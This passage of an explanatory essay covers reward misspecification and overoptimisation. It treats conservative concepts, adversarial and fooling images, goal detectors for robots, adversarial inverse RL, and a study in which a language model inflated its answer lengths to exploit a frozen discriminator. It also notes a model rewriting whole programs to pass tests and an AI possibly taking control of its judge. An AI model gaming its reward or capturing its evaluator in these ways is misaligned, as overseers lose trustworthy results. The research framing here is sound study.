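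The arithmetic also shows that satisficing removes nearly all of the incentive to choose extreme designs. The machine gets almost all of its possible gain from the first centimetre, and a small penalty for unusual designs would outweigh the rest. Yudkowsky's case against satisficing is strongest for a machine that pursues any improvement, however small.

The operators could instead let the machine stop at the first plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. This would remove its reason to prefer 2 mm to 19 cm, but would not give it a reason to avoid 2 mm. If its planning software happens to list the cheapest designs first, it will choose the tiny ones.

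### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the machine searches widely, finds the unusual options and can carry them out. Yudkowsky expects a machine with Hibbard's goal to appear to work well while it is too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. The learned goal must also differ from the intended one in a way the search can exploit. In the steel example the goal omits length, and in the log-odds example it rewards more of a feature than anyone wanted.

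*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal version of Russell's remark. It models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. The paper shows exactly when optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also shows that people can get better results by updating the reward as the machine optimises it.

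Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed reward must contain about what people want before a very capable machine can safely maximise it. Under their assumptions,

bits of information ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some chance that a capable machine could bring it about, averaged over the environments the machine might face, and p is the highest of these chances. D measures how far the required standard is above what the machine would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. If an arbitrary reward gives a result of about 0.01 and the standard is 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photograph. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes.

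Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher. For a machine that maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that a 2 mm screwdriver is useless would not help predict whether a 3 mm one is useless too.

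They relax this by grouping similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes in a group are all equally attainable. But a broad group such as "ordinary screwdrivers" contains many outcomes, and a capable machine could nearly always produce one of them, so p is close to 1 and the formula requires only a few bits. The theorem therefore supports the screwdriver argument mainly where people's values are too irregular for a learner to generalise from one case to another.

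### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues propose that the machine learn a conservative concept, which is simple but includes as little as possible beyond the examples. Suppose someone accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept and rejects only even numbers.

| Rule | What it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 numbers |
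| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 numbers |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 numbers |

All four rules fit the examples. A machine told to produce the largest number in the category would never finish under the first rule, and would return 19 under the others. The last rule admits the fewest numbers because it only lists the examples. Taylor and colleagues note that a machine with a rule like this could never make a new screwdriver, because it couldn't copy any of the 10,000 examples to the precision of the scans. They want a rule stricter than the first but looser than the last.

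Yudkowsky's usual example is a machine that has seen five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups is unlikely to involve poison. The machine's operators could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but they might then need one with ricin and another with radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would rely more on the positive examples to exclude poisons. None of the five burritos contains any of these substances, so a narrow rule might exclude them all without anyone having to think of them. The rule has to describe the burrito itself rather than its appearance, since a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one.

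The drawback is that the machine will reject some good food. In MIRI's published talk, Taylor accepts this because wrongly rejecting a good sandwich is less risky than accepting a toxic one.

A conservative rule would require new screwdrivers to be between 10 and 30 cm long, because every example was. If the proportions are also fixed, the machine makes 800 screwdrivers from the steel, all exactly 10 cm long. These are short but usable, so the harm is much smaller than with 100 million useless ones. But the best plan still lies on the boundary. A narrower range of 18 to 22 cm would give 137 screwdrivers, all 18 cm long.

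When a rule has many limits, the machine may reach several of them at once. Suppose three measurements, such as shaft thickness, handle length and hardness, are independent, and the machine gains by making each as low as the rule allows. About 100 of the 10,000 examples are in the lowest hundredth for any one measurement, but only one object in a million would be in the lowest hundredth for all three. The object the machine makes could therefore be within the range of the examples on every measurement and still be unlike any of them. A better rule would describe which combinations of measurements occur.

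Taylor and colleagues suggest automatically finding the important features of the examples and generating new objects that resemble the examples in those features. They add that the feature extractor might have its own edge cases. They are also unsure whether "conservative concept" is a real category or only an intuition about caution.

### Christiano's two readings of the burrito problem

Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that machines need a special method for learning conservative concepts. In a comment on the burrito problem, he suggested that a machine should consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, instead of whatever is most burrito-like.

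This works well in the steel example if the machine's hypotheses include the right ones. Suppose it gives a probability of 90 per cent to "anything with the right tip" and 10 per cent to "anything with the right tip that is 10 to 30 cm long". A 2 mm object with the right tip then has a 90 per cent chance of being a screwdriver, while a 20 cm one is certain to be. The machine therefore makes normal screwdrivers, even though it gives the correct hypothesis a probability of only 10 per cent. But if it maximises the expected number of screwdrivers, it will make the tiny ones, because their expected number is 90 million. Christiano's suggestion deals with the omitted variable only if the machine prioritises certainty over quantity.

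Yudkowsky replied that if the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the score may keep rising with freshness, so the machine may aim for a burrito fresher than any normal one. He agreed that a hypothesis such as "a burrito can't be too fresh" might prevent this, and that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism, but he wasn't confident that either would happen automatically.

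Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two readings of the problem. The first requires the machine to extend the concept of a burrito from a few examples to new cases in the way people intended, and he felt "hopeless" about this. The second defines a burrito as whatever some judging process would accept given enough time, and people can run that process. A machine that learned to make things that are definitely burritos would then earn a high reward, so ordinary training would encourage it to be careful.

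The second reading deals with both mechanisms as long as the judge notices what is wrong. A judge who looks at the whole screwdriver will reject a 2 mm one, whatever its tip is like, and a judge who only says yes or no gives no extra credit for an x of 10. But Yudkowsky objected that the machine might take control of the judging process, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about.

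Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the machine. If the judge examines 1 per cent of the burritos, it can spend 50 times as much computation on each as the machine spent making it, and still increase total computation by only half. He called making such a judge reliable the biggest open problem for his approach. Occasional checks should discourage the machine from regularly producing bad burritos, but they can miss a single poisoned one.

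### The ordinary faces made by generative models

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving a single component out of a machine's goal could lose almost everything. If the goal left out boredom, for example, the machine might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from what machine learning has achieved since 2008 and replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face.

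A person listing human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. A program that learns from a large amount of data is less likely to make this kind of mistake. Grace points to a website of portraits generated by a program trained on photographs. Almost every face on it looks normal, though she did once see one made of neon green goo.

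Nate Soares answered that he would be impressed when the image a system rated most face-like looked human. Defenders of the objection said that nobody generates faces by searching for the most face-like image. A typical GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and when one defender set all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, the result was an ordinary face. Soares's supporters replied that pursuing a goal requires measuring how good an outcome is, not how common it is. The most probable essay is not the best one, so a machine asked for the best has to search for the highest score.

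In the log-odds example, choosing the most probable screwdriver instead of the highest-scoring one would solve the problem, because the screwdrivers' own curve peaks at x = 2. But when cases have many parts, the most probable one can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. People still almost always see about 60 heads, because so many more sequences have about that number.

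The same thing happens with images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in small steps. They stopped this process partway and switched to a path designed to reach images of much higher probability. Depending on how much noise was left at the switch, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

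Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring a photograph always raised the probability assigned to it by a model trained on portraits, and that more blur raised it further. The less information an image contained, the more probable it tended to be, with a correlation of 97 per cent. Their search was approximate, so even more probable images may exist. The models still produce good faces in normal use because they draw samples instead of searching for the most probable image.

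Grace's objection is a strong answer to the problem of omitted variables. A learner that had modelled screwdrivers as thoroughly as these programs model faces would have learned that they are never 2 mm long. The objection is weaker against the problem of scores that keep rising, because generating typical faces does not test what happens when a machine maximises a score. People can also judge a face at a glance, and a bad one does no harm, whereas a plan for a factory or hospital may look good to everyone who checks it and still go badly.

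Some of Grace's defenders argue that future machines could plan the way current programs make pictures, by sampling from plans like those people make while favouring the ones that lead to good results. This would be closer to matching a demonstrator than to maximising a reward, and would have a similar drawback, since plans that resemble past ones may not achieve much that is new. The more strongly the machine favours good results, the more the outcome depends on what the scoring model rates highest. Soares expects that to look strange, and anyone can check this for image classifiers by searching for the images they rate highest.

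## Image classifiers and robot goal detectors pushed to their maximum

Two teams published such searches on neural networks at the end of 2014. These networks turn an image's pixel values into a score for each category by taking weighted sums in many layers. Training adjusts the weights until labelled photographs score highest in the right category. The teams kept the weights fixed and changed the image instead.

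### The panda and the gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked for wrong answers very close to real photographs. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints their best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon after a change too small to see. They found the change with what they call the fast gradient sign method:

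new image = old image + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient gives whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the network's error. Every value then moves by the same amount, ε, in that direction. Here ε was 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the average size of a weight is m. Moving every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 the score rises by about 1,054m. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and, if all the weights are equally large, would typically move the score by less than 3m. A network can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on an image that somebody has altered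 specifically to raise a score.

A simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits wrong and 99 per cent of altered ones, although people can still read the altered digits. The most damaging alteration is the pattern of plus and minus signs in the classifier's weights, which to a person has no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

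The altered panda shows only that a small change can switch the network's label from panda to gibbon without making the picture look any more like a gibbon. It is not the image that the network rates most gibbon-like.

### Unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images of any kind that would get the highest scores from two neural networks. The score was the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to a category. An evolutionary algorithm kept the best image so far for each category, made random changes to copies of it, and replaced it whenever a copy scored higher. One network, LeNet, was trained to recognise digits from 60,000 handwritten examples. The other, AlexNet, was trained to recognise 1,000 categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

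One version of the algorithm changed pixels independently, starting from random static. In fewer than 50 generations it found static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across its categories was about 22 per cent, though 45 categories had an image at 99 per cent or more. Another version built images from regular patterns, such as stripes and symmetrical shapes. Its images reached a median confidence of 88 per cent in 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs.

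People could not tell what most of these images were supposed to be, but once they knew the category, they could often see where the score came from. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. These features distinguish the category from the other 999, so the search could reach a high score without the rest of the object. Many images repeated one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score, as extra x did in the log-odds example.

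The pattern generator could produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used the same kind of generator to breed images of recognisable objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often labelled these sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognisable images too. Their results weren't limited to one network. When the researchers averaged the confidence of three networks, the algorithm still found images scoring at least 90 per cent for 231 categories.

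Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its categories. The region it assigns to baseballs may be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside the region can get high confidence even if it resembles none of those photographs. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount such images. Such a model is close to the conservative concept that Taylor and colleagues proposed, but in 2014 none could handle ImageNet.

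### Training on the failures

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix this by putting the fooling images in a category of their own and retraining the network. This failed for the digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the algorithm still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder in the category for generated images. It had learned the pattern generator's style, much as Dietterich's classifier had learned the air bubbles. A search that produced images in another style might still have fooled it.

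Even before retraining, cats and dogs were among the categories in which the network was hardest to fool. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The network was trained on more images of cats and dogs than of anything else, and ImageNet includes many similar breeds, so an image that scores well as a Japanese spaniel must also score badly as a Blenheim spaniel. If the second reason is correct, it supports the earlier point that the right negative examples bring the maximum closer to a typical case.

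Goodfellow and colleagues had more success with small alterations. At every training step, they altered digits to fool the current version of the network and kept the original labels. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent, so the alterations had to be found by a search. After training on the altered digits, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

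### Maximising a robust classifier

Later researchers developed this into adversarial training, which minimises the error on the worst small change to each image:

average over training images of [largest error over all small changes δ to the image]

A classifier trained in this way is called robust. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) repeated the search with a robust classifier and got recognisable animals and objects. They started from a random image with the average colours and pixel correlations of the category, then changed it to raise the category's score. They also used this method to fill in missing parts of photographs and turn rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures.

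This is evidence that maximising a learned score doesn't always produce something strange. Tiny changes can't move a robust classifier's score much, so the search has to make visible changes, and these turned out to be meaningful. This worked even though the classifier labelled only 45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57 per cent for AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had fooled easily.

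However, Santurkar and colleagues let the search move only a limited distance from its starting image, so they didn't look for the highest score any image could get. Robust training also doesn't guarantee that the classifier has learned the right features. If it can tell two categories apart by their backgrounds, maximising its score won't produce the right object. Santurkar and colleagues ran into this problem with one robust classifier for horses and zebras.

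The evaluation by Santurkar and colleagues contains a small case of overoptimisation. The Inception Score rates generated pictures by how another trained network classifies them. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time. They did much worse than BigGAN's on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too, so the scoring network's confidence in them was probably too high.

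*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen category. This produced better pictures than steering with an ordinary classifier. The classifier doesn't have to define a good picture by itself, because the diffusion model has learned what images normally look like.

### Goal detectors as rewards

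Robots can use a classifier much as the screwdriver machine does. To reward a robot for pushing a mug onto a coaster, a programmer would normally need software that locates both objects in the camera image. It is easier to photograph some mugs on coasters. A goal detector is a classifier trained on pictures of success and failure, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the current image showing success.

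Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warn that a robot can learn to exploit such a detector. Reinforcement learning takes it into states unlike the training pictures, and the detector wrongly scores some of them as successes. Their remedy, called VICE, keeps retraining the detector on what the robot does:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
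2. The detector learns to distinguish the user's examples of success from the states the robot has just reached.
3. The robot practises to raise its score on the new detector, and the loop repeats.

If the robot finds a state that fools the detector, that state becomes a negative example in the next round. Fu, Singh and colleagues compared VICE with a detector trained once, in advance, with states from a randomly moving robot as the examples of failure. The table shows the average final distance from the goal in three simulated tasks, so lower is better. The last column is for a robot that received a point whenever it was truly in the goal region.

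| Task | Detector trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a target | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its target and made hardly any progress with the fixed detector. In a variant where it had to reach the target only once, it finished 3.93 metres away on average, further than it started.

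VICE did better than the true success signal on two of the tasks. The true signal rewards an ant only when it reaches the goal, while the learned reward gives partial credit for getting closer. These distances therefore reflect both how hard a reward was to exploit and how much guidance it gave.

### Asking a person about the highest score

VICE needed as many as 10,000 examples of success in these tests. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a real robot arm with 80 examples per task. From time to time, a person also labelled one of the robot's images as a success or failure. Choosing the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last label worked better than the common approach of choosing the images the detector was least sure about, which didn't work very well. The robot seeks out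 high scores and only a wrongly high score can mislead it, so it helped that the person was, in effect, checking the detector's current maximum for edge cases.

The success rates come from ten trials of each finished policy:

| Task | Detector trained once | Robot's own states as negatives | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
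| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 answers from a person for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and between one and a half and four hours of practice. Results were uneven when the robot's own states were the only negative examples. Singh and colleagues explain that VICE normally needs many positive examples to avoid overfitting to accidental details of the few pictures it has. Each "yes" from the person added another positive example.

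The robot may not have fooled the detector every time, despite the zeros in the first column. In two of the team's three simulated tasks, most runs also failed when the robot received the true success signal, because it rarely reached the goal by chance and had nothing to learn from. The improvement probably comes from both a smoother reward and fewer exploits.

A hand-written reward did no better on the cloth task. Singh and colleagues rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to the final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line and the cloth didn't end up over the box, because the reward didn't depend on the cloth.

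### From goal detectors to imitation

The same loop can use complete demonstrations instead of pictures of the outcome. Researchers developed this version from the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, which compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals expected under the model. Calculating the expected totals requires considering every possible trajectory, which is feasible for road networks but not for a robot arm whose joints can move in endless ways.

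Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate these totals from the robot's own attempts. The robot doesn't produce trajectories with the probabilities the model assigns to them, so each attempt receives a weight to correct for this:

weight of a trajectory = exp(its learned reward) / probability that the robot produces it

After each reward update, the robot improves its policy a little, and its next attempts give a better estimate. The reward is itself a neural network, so nobody has to list the features in advance. A few months later, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proved that a method of this kind is equivalent to a GAN. The robot is the generator, and a discriminator learns to tell its trajectories from the demonstrator's.

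Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate should learn a reward. They analyse the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each combination of state and action. Matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure reproduces the demonstrator's totals for every possible feature, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method matches only the features a programmer has listed. Ho and Ermon prove that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, matches the occupancy measure exactly. The reward is adjusted until the learner's visits match the demonstrator's.

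Matching the recordings exactly is impractical when their number is limited, because the learner could never do anything they left out. A method called GAIL therefore trains a discriminator on individual states and actions and makes the learner's behaviour hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's. In a later comparison, GAIL scored about 1,359 on the simulated ant from 50 demonstrations, while the demonstrator scored 1,538.

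### Why a finished discriminator ranks nothing

For any state and action, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = demonstrator's frequency / (demonstrator's frequency + learner's frequency)

Suppose a demonstrator turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time, while a new learner turns left and right equally often. The learner's reward for each turn is the log-odds that the turn came from the demonstrator, log D − log(1 − D), where D is a classifier's estimate of that probability.

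| Stage | Turn | Demonstrator | Learner | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Left | 80% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Start of training | Right | 20% | 50% | 0.29 | −0.92 |
| End of training | Left | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| End of training | Right | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, the reward correctly pushes the learner towards the left. At the end, D is one half for both turns. This is the constant reward that Ng and Russell had to rule out, and a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer either turn.

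The formula gives zero divided by zero for actions that neither the demonstrator nor the learner takes. A real network still outputs a number for these actions, but the demonstrations don't determine it. A new agent that explores widely could find that some of them score highly.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the discriminator so that a usable reward remains when training ends:

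D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the learner's probability of taking the action. The program already has this value, so only f has to be learned. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still one half, but exp(f) must now equal the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. In the example, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right, so it still ranks left above right.

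But this f only describes what the demonstrator does at each junction, not what they are trying to reach. If the left-hand road closes, it gives no help in choosing another route. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that comes from the training environment. The reward to keep is g, which depends only on the state. It equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a further condition.

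### Training a fresh agent on the result

The saved reward has worked on some tasks and not others. Finn and colleagues taught a real robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using 25 to 30 demonstrations of each. (A reward they wrote by hand for the dish task had made the robot so rough that it cracked a plate.) They then moved the rack slot or the target cup, and compared training a new policy on the saved reward with continuing to learn the reward while the robot practised in the new position.

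| Task | New policy on the saved reward | Reward and policy learned together |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds | 34% | 84.7% |

Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. Further attempts in the new position provide examples of failures that the saved reward was never trained to exclude. For such tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

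Adversarial IRL was designed to do better here, and its state-only reward taught the damaged ant to crawl. That ant scored 130 on the true reward, while one trained directly on the true reward scored 316. A GAIL policy copied from the healthy ant scored −59. In another test, Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a maze after training. Only agents with the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Agents whose reward also depended on the action followed the old path, which was now blocked.

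A good result on a simulated robot doesn't always mean the learned reward is good. Gleave and Toyer point out that some implementations force the reward to be positive until the trial ends, so an agent can collect more reward by making the trial last longer. In Hopper, a standard task with a one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the trial ends is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour. A method could pass this test without learning anything from the demonstrations, so Gleave and Toyer recommend trials of fixed length.

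*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also retrained agents on a saved reward in changed versions of the ant and maze environments, where no demonstrations were available. According to the paper, Fu and colleagues' method was the only other IRL method known to have shown such transfer for continuous movement. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still described learning rewards that transfer to changed environments as a key challenge. The newer approaches it lists include a 2023 method by Szot and colleagues, which adjusts the reward according to how closely a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations.

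## Language models trained on a reward learned from demonstrations

The mathematics used for the robots also applies to language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The outcome of each action is certain, because the new text is the old text plus the token. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses this description to show that supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model from example answers, is behavioural cloning, so it learns no reward.

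Developers of language models have mostly got rewards from comparisons between answers, or from programs that check whether an answer is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this work as a branch of IRL. A few teams have returned to learning the reward from demonstrations, and one recorded in detail what a model did when it maximised that reward.

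### Eight features and a frozen discriminator

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, worked with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Their demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, a much larger model, half written for adults and half for children. They first fine-tuned Qwen on these answers, then trained a discriminator to tell the demonstrations from Qwen's own answers. The discriminator doesn't read the text. Its only inputs are eight features:

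- helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model scores from 1 to 10
- the shares of the answer devoted to each of five topics, which a program extracts from the texts
- length in tokens, divided by 2,048, the most that Qwen may write

The discriminator takes a weighted sum of 44 terms: the features, their squares and the product of every pair. It converts the sum into D, the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. An answer with D = 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69, one with 0.9 gets −0.11, and one with 0.99 gets −0.01. Unlike the log-odds in the screwdriver example, this reward can never rise above zero. But it increases whenever D does, so the answer with the highest D gets the highest reward.

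In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator and trained Qwen to maximise its score. They could read off what the discriminator had learned about length:

| Audience | Length | Length squared | Length × helpfulness | Length × harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2.57 | 2.75 | −1.78 | 2.68 |
| Children | 3.75 | 0.88 | −4.52 | 4.32 |

The discriminator multiplies each term by its coefficient and adds the result to the log-odds that the answer is a demonstration. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, which is 0.26 on the discriminator's scale. Counting only the first two columns, lengthening an answer from that average to 1,480 tokens, or 0.72, multiplies the odds by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Both squared terms have positive coefficients, so the combined contribution of these columns has no peak, and each extra token adds more than the last.

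The other two columns make the effect of length depend on the rest of the answer. Leaving the topics aside, the same lengthening still multiplies the odds by about 8 for an answer to a child that scores 9 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. For a refusal that scores 2 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, it multiplies them by about 41. The reward therefore increases most with length when an answer is safe but of little use.

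During training, the mean length of Qwen's answers rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, nearly three times the length of the demonstrations.

### When the copies look more expert than the expert

Wiliński and colleagues tracked the discriminator's performance using AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the model. Suppose two demonstrations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two of the model's answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The demonstration scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. A perfect discriminator has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5.

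With the frozen discriminator, AUC on held-out prompts fell to 0.076, meaning that in about 92 of 100 pairs the discriminator scored Qwen's answer as more like a demonstration than the demonstration itself. The answers had also moved far from the demonstrations in length, which is evidence against another possible explanation for the low AUC, that the model had become better than its demonstrators.

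Training on the learned reward also made the answers worse. Wiliński and colleagues had another language model compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original Qwen's on 400 held-out prompts for each audience. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned model won 79.0 per cent of comparisons before it trained on the learned reward and 58.1 per cent afterwards. Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement on the original, maximising the reward had undone most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

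This reward may have been so poor because training started from a fine-tuned model. After fine-tuning, Qwen's answers were already hard to tell from the demonstrations. In a parallel run from the same model, the discriminator began with an AUC of 0.52, little better than guessing. A discriminator this weak must base its score on small or accidental differences, which training then amplifies. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original Qwen, whose answers were easier to tell from the demonstrations, the frozen reward did not produce the same growth in length.

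### Refitting the discriminator

In the parallel run, Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator as Qwen's answers changed. Each fit gave half the weight to the initial data and half to answers from the last 30 training steps, paired with demonstrations. Refitting changed only the coefficients, not the features. Mean answer length ended near 648 tokens and AUC near 0.54, and the win rate rose to 85.8 per cent.

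Refitting turned the long answers that had exploited the reward into negative examples, as it does with a robot's goal detector. The discriminator reaches an AUC of one half when the two sets of answers have the same averages on all 44 terms. Abbeel and Ng's matching condition also requires equal averages, but over a shorter list of features.

Wiliński and colleagues also removed length from the features and repeated the comparison. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen.

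| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When the reward had no length feature, freezing it made little difference. The frozen reward was still imperfect, but Qwen did not learn to exploit it in a damaging way in this amount of training. A programmer who knew which feature would cause trouble could therefore leave it out. Refitting doesn't require knowing this in advance, and it keeps length in the reward, where it can legitimately help describe the demonstrations.

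Qwen's answers improved over the refitted run from the fine-tuned model, even though a measure of their distance from the demonstrations across all eight features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. A simpler reward did better than the method with Gemma, another small model. The method won 61.8 per cent of comparisons after fine-tuning, while a reward equal to the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9 per cent.

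The study has other limits. Its demonstrations came from a language model rather than people, and a single language model judged the answers, so some of the measured gain may reflect that model's bias toward certain styles or lengths. The confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. The large growth in length occurred in one pair of runs, so it is a clear example of the failure but weak evidence of how common it is.

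### Other rewards learned from example answers

In the earlier *Inverse-RLignment* project, Sun and van der Schaar had already warned that a discriminator might learn where an answer came from instead of what made it good. If GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a smaller model writes the other answers, the discriminator may be able to separate them by the verbs and layouts GPT-4 uses most. They therefore took both sets of answers from the same small model, using answers from after fine-tuning as positive examples and answers from before it as negative ones. They kept the learned reward fixed and used it only to choose the best of several answers. GPT-4 rated the chosen answers above the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones in 68 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 93 per cent on helpfulness.

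*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses demonstrations to teach a language model to reason. The same model writes answers and acts as a critic, which compares an expert's answer with one of the model's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. Training became unstable when the critic judged answers one at a time, because it can only guess when the imitations are nearly perfect. On an arithmetic puzzle, the paired version reached 54.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.7 per cent for fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent for training with a program that checks answers. The critic also trained on a store of past answers, without which accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent.

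Where a checking program exists, demonstrations can add what it leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

A model trained to repair faulty code received no reward for a repair that failed the tests, and little for one that passed but looked unlike a programmer's work. When the reward depended only on the tests, the model learned to rewrite whole programs. When it also depended on resemblance to programmers' work, the model made small repairs, as people do, and its accuracy still rose from 50 to 65 per cent.

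Damani and colleagues also found that their discriminator relied heavily on length when it read complete stories. The length of the model's stories swung up and down as the model and discriminator trained against each other. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

### How a search selects for errors

The reward had only 44 terms, so inspecting them revealed the length shortcut. Most learned rewards are large neural networks, which nobody can read this way, but we can still work out how their mistakes affect a search.

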